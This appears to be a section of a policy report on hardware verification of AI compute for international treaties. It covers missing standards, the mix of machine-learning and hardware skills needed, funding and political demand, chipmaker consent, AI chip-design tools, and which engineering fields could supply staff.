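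Finally, nobody has agreed on what a device must do to pass. An engineer designing an emergency stop for a press can look up the permitted failure rate in a standard, but no such number exists for a network tap or a sealed AI server. Longview considers FIPS 140-3, the current standard for bank security modules, a good starting point but expects that AI chips will need new research. CNAS wanted the US standards agency, NIST, to write technical standards and reference designs. Without them, Lucid has had to choose its own targets. It is also unclear what to measure. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI* asks governments and AI developers which claims matter most, because some tools can check only one kind. A team could spend two years on a device that proves a cluster did no training, then find that the treaty instead restricts which models the cluster may run.

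### How far machine-learning skill goes

People who work on AI safety usually come from machine learning, and some hardware specialists argue that this leaves them poorly equipped to solve these problems. Amodo's grades are the best evidence for that view. In recomputation, the part closest to machine learning has advanced while the servers, cabling and physical security have not. Cankaya's recruiting list in *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector*, published under the name nacicankaya, also supports it. The list includes FPGA engineers, data center network engineers, specialists in silicon photonics (optical circuits on chips), analog engineers, cryptographers, experts in formal verification, hardware security testers and people who build trading hardware. Machine-learning systems engineers are the only technical specialists on it whose main subject is AI.

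The argument is weaker for devices that have to interpret what they measure. Rahman and Tajdari's classifier needed little new hardware, and its worst result came from a disguise that fooled the algorithm. Sarbakysh and Moskvin ran a useful first test of traffic limits with only software and four rented chips. Amodo itself is hiring machine-learning engineers.

Machine learning expertise is also needed to judge whether the devices measure the right thing. Ansari describes a developer who trains a large model above a legal compute threshold, never releases it, and uses its outputs to train a smaller model that stays below the threshold. A perfect meter would correctly measure the compute used in each run, but someone who understands training has to decide whether the first run counts toward the second model. Fine-tuning (further training of a finished model) typically takes less than 1 percent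 of the original compute and can still add dangerous abilities. Models also increasingly gain ability by computing for longer when they answer, and Ansari found almost no work on governing that with hardware.

So the claim holds for locks, sensors and cables, but not for the field as a whole. A machine-learning researcher designing a tamper-responding enclosure alone would probably repeat mistakes that makers of payment terminals corrected decades ago, and a hardware engineer working alone could build an excellent instrument for a training method that developers no longer use.

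### Money, demand and consent

It is less clear that engineers are the scarcest resource. The Future of Life Institute initiated a workshop in Berkeley that about 40 people from companies, universities and nonprofits attended. One attendee, nacicankaya, came away thinking that talent, funding and coordination were all holding the field back. These shortages are hard to separate because many engineers with the right skills already have good jobs and would need a salary to leave them. The number of suitable applicants for each vacancy would help settle the question, but employers rarely publish it.

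If an engineer costs £150,000 a year including equipment, the 42 to 88 person-years for guarantee processors would cost about £6 million to £13 million. That is a small sum for the chip industry but a large one for a field that has spent less than £15 million in its history. A single government program could afford it.

Political demand may be harder to get than money. People at the Berkeley workshop disagreed about whether a tested, ready verification system would change what leaders decide. Some thought it would, because the usual excuse for racing is that nobody can check whether rivals have slowed down. Others replied that governments now see more to gain than to fear from faster AI, and that verification alone would not change this. The group also knew of almost no researchers in mainland China working on treaty verification, which is a serious gap for a system that both sides would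 have to trust.

tomsmilton sees more demand, citing more than 1,300 AI company employees who called for such tools in 2026 and interest from both Anthropic and OpenAI. Employees can't sign treaties, though, and interest is not an order for equipment. Harack and colleagues expect the balance to vary by subject. They are fairly hopeful about rules for data centers, but think that detailed rules for AI in mobile devices such as weapons face severe political obstacles, which more engineers would not remove.

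For work inside the chip, the manufacturer's consent seems harder to get than engineers. Nobody has publicly demonstrated the firmware license that Petrie thought would take three months, and the manufacturer's control over signing firmware could more easily explain that than a shortage of engineers. CNAS proposed that the government promise chipmakers easier exports if they built in a specified set of security features. This would cost no public money, but it would work only while the government was willing to allow sales to the countries in question.

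Network taps need the consent of the data center's owner instead, and a small demonstration can use rented or purchased machines. A few more engineers and a few million pounds could visibly advance this approach within a year or two. Installing the taps in a rival state's data centers would still require a political agreement.

### AI tools for designing chips

AI systems may reduce the need for some of this labor. *Normal Computing raises $50M from Samsung Catalyst* (Goldman, 2026) describes a startup that uses AI to help semiconductor companies design chips more efficiently. The $50M is more than twice tomsmilton's estimate of what the world has spent on verification. *Cognichip raises $33M to speed up chip development with AI* (SiliconANGLE, 2025) describes another startup, which promises to cut the manual work in chip design with a purpose-built model. Neither the investments nor the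 promises show how many engineers such tools could replace.

AI tools will probably speed up some of this work more than the rest. The most promising uses are writing firmware, simulating circuits and searching for software flaws, because a computer can check much of the result. OpenAI has already used its strongest models to attack its own offline training environment. Faster design tools could shorten development, but not the years owners take to replace their chips or the months of heating needed to test whether an enclosure's sensors drift. Attackers can also use AI tools, which makes independent testing more urgent.

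### From cars, payment terminals, defense and data centers

Engineers need less knowledge of AI to join this field than its subject suggests. Amodo's *Field Specialist*, a job advertisement for a technical lead, requires a strong grounding in electronics or physics and experience building hardware, preferably with security features. It lists exposure to AI safety only as desirable. The new lead spends the first weeks learning to turn a worry about AI into a checkable claim, then into an engineering problem, a specification and a work plan. For example, if the claim is that a cluster only answers users, the specification has to state which cables to monitor, how much traffic to allow and how often the alarm may be wrong.

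Automotive engineers know how to make a small computer work for 15 years in heat and vibration, how to update it remotely without disabling it, and how to argue that a system is safe. They also have some experience with hostile owners, because drivers alter engine software and wind back odometers. They would have to adjust to attackers who have laboratories and to a product whose purpose may change every year as training methods change.

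Engineers who design payment hardware probably have the closest experience. They design tamper meshes, load secret keys in factories and submit their devices to outside laboratories. Their experience can also correct optimistic designs. Drawing on research into smartcards and payment terminals, Ansari suspects that Petrie's 40,000 transistors per security block will be too few once designers add protection against power measurements and voltage glitches. But a card terminal uses a few watts and an AI chip can use more than a thousand, so these engineers would need help with cooling and fast connections. They would also need a stricter standard for acceptable losses, because nobody can reverse the theft of a model the way a bank can refund a fraudulent payment.

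Defense engineers have worked against states, both as attackers and as protectors of equipment that might be captured. Adjusting to openness is difficult for them because a treaty device has to convince a rival government, whose experts will want the full design, and some of what defense engineers know is classified.

Data center engineers would know things that security specialists often don't, such as which parts fail every week, how technicians label cables in practice, and how long an operator will tolerate a machine being out of service. But most have spent their careers helping the operator keep the machines running. In verification, they would have to consider that the operator might be cheating, and check what else someone could have done to a machine each time it was opened for a routine repair.
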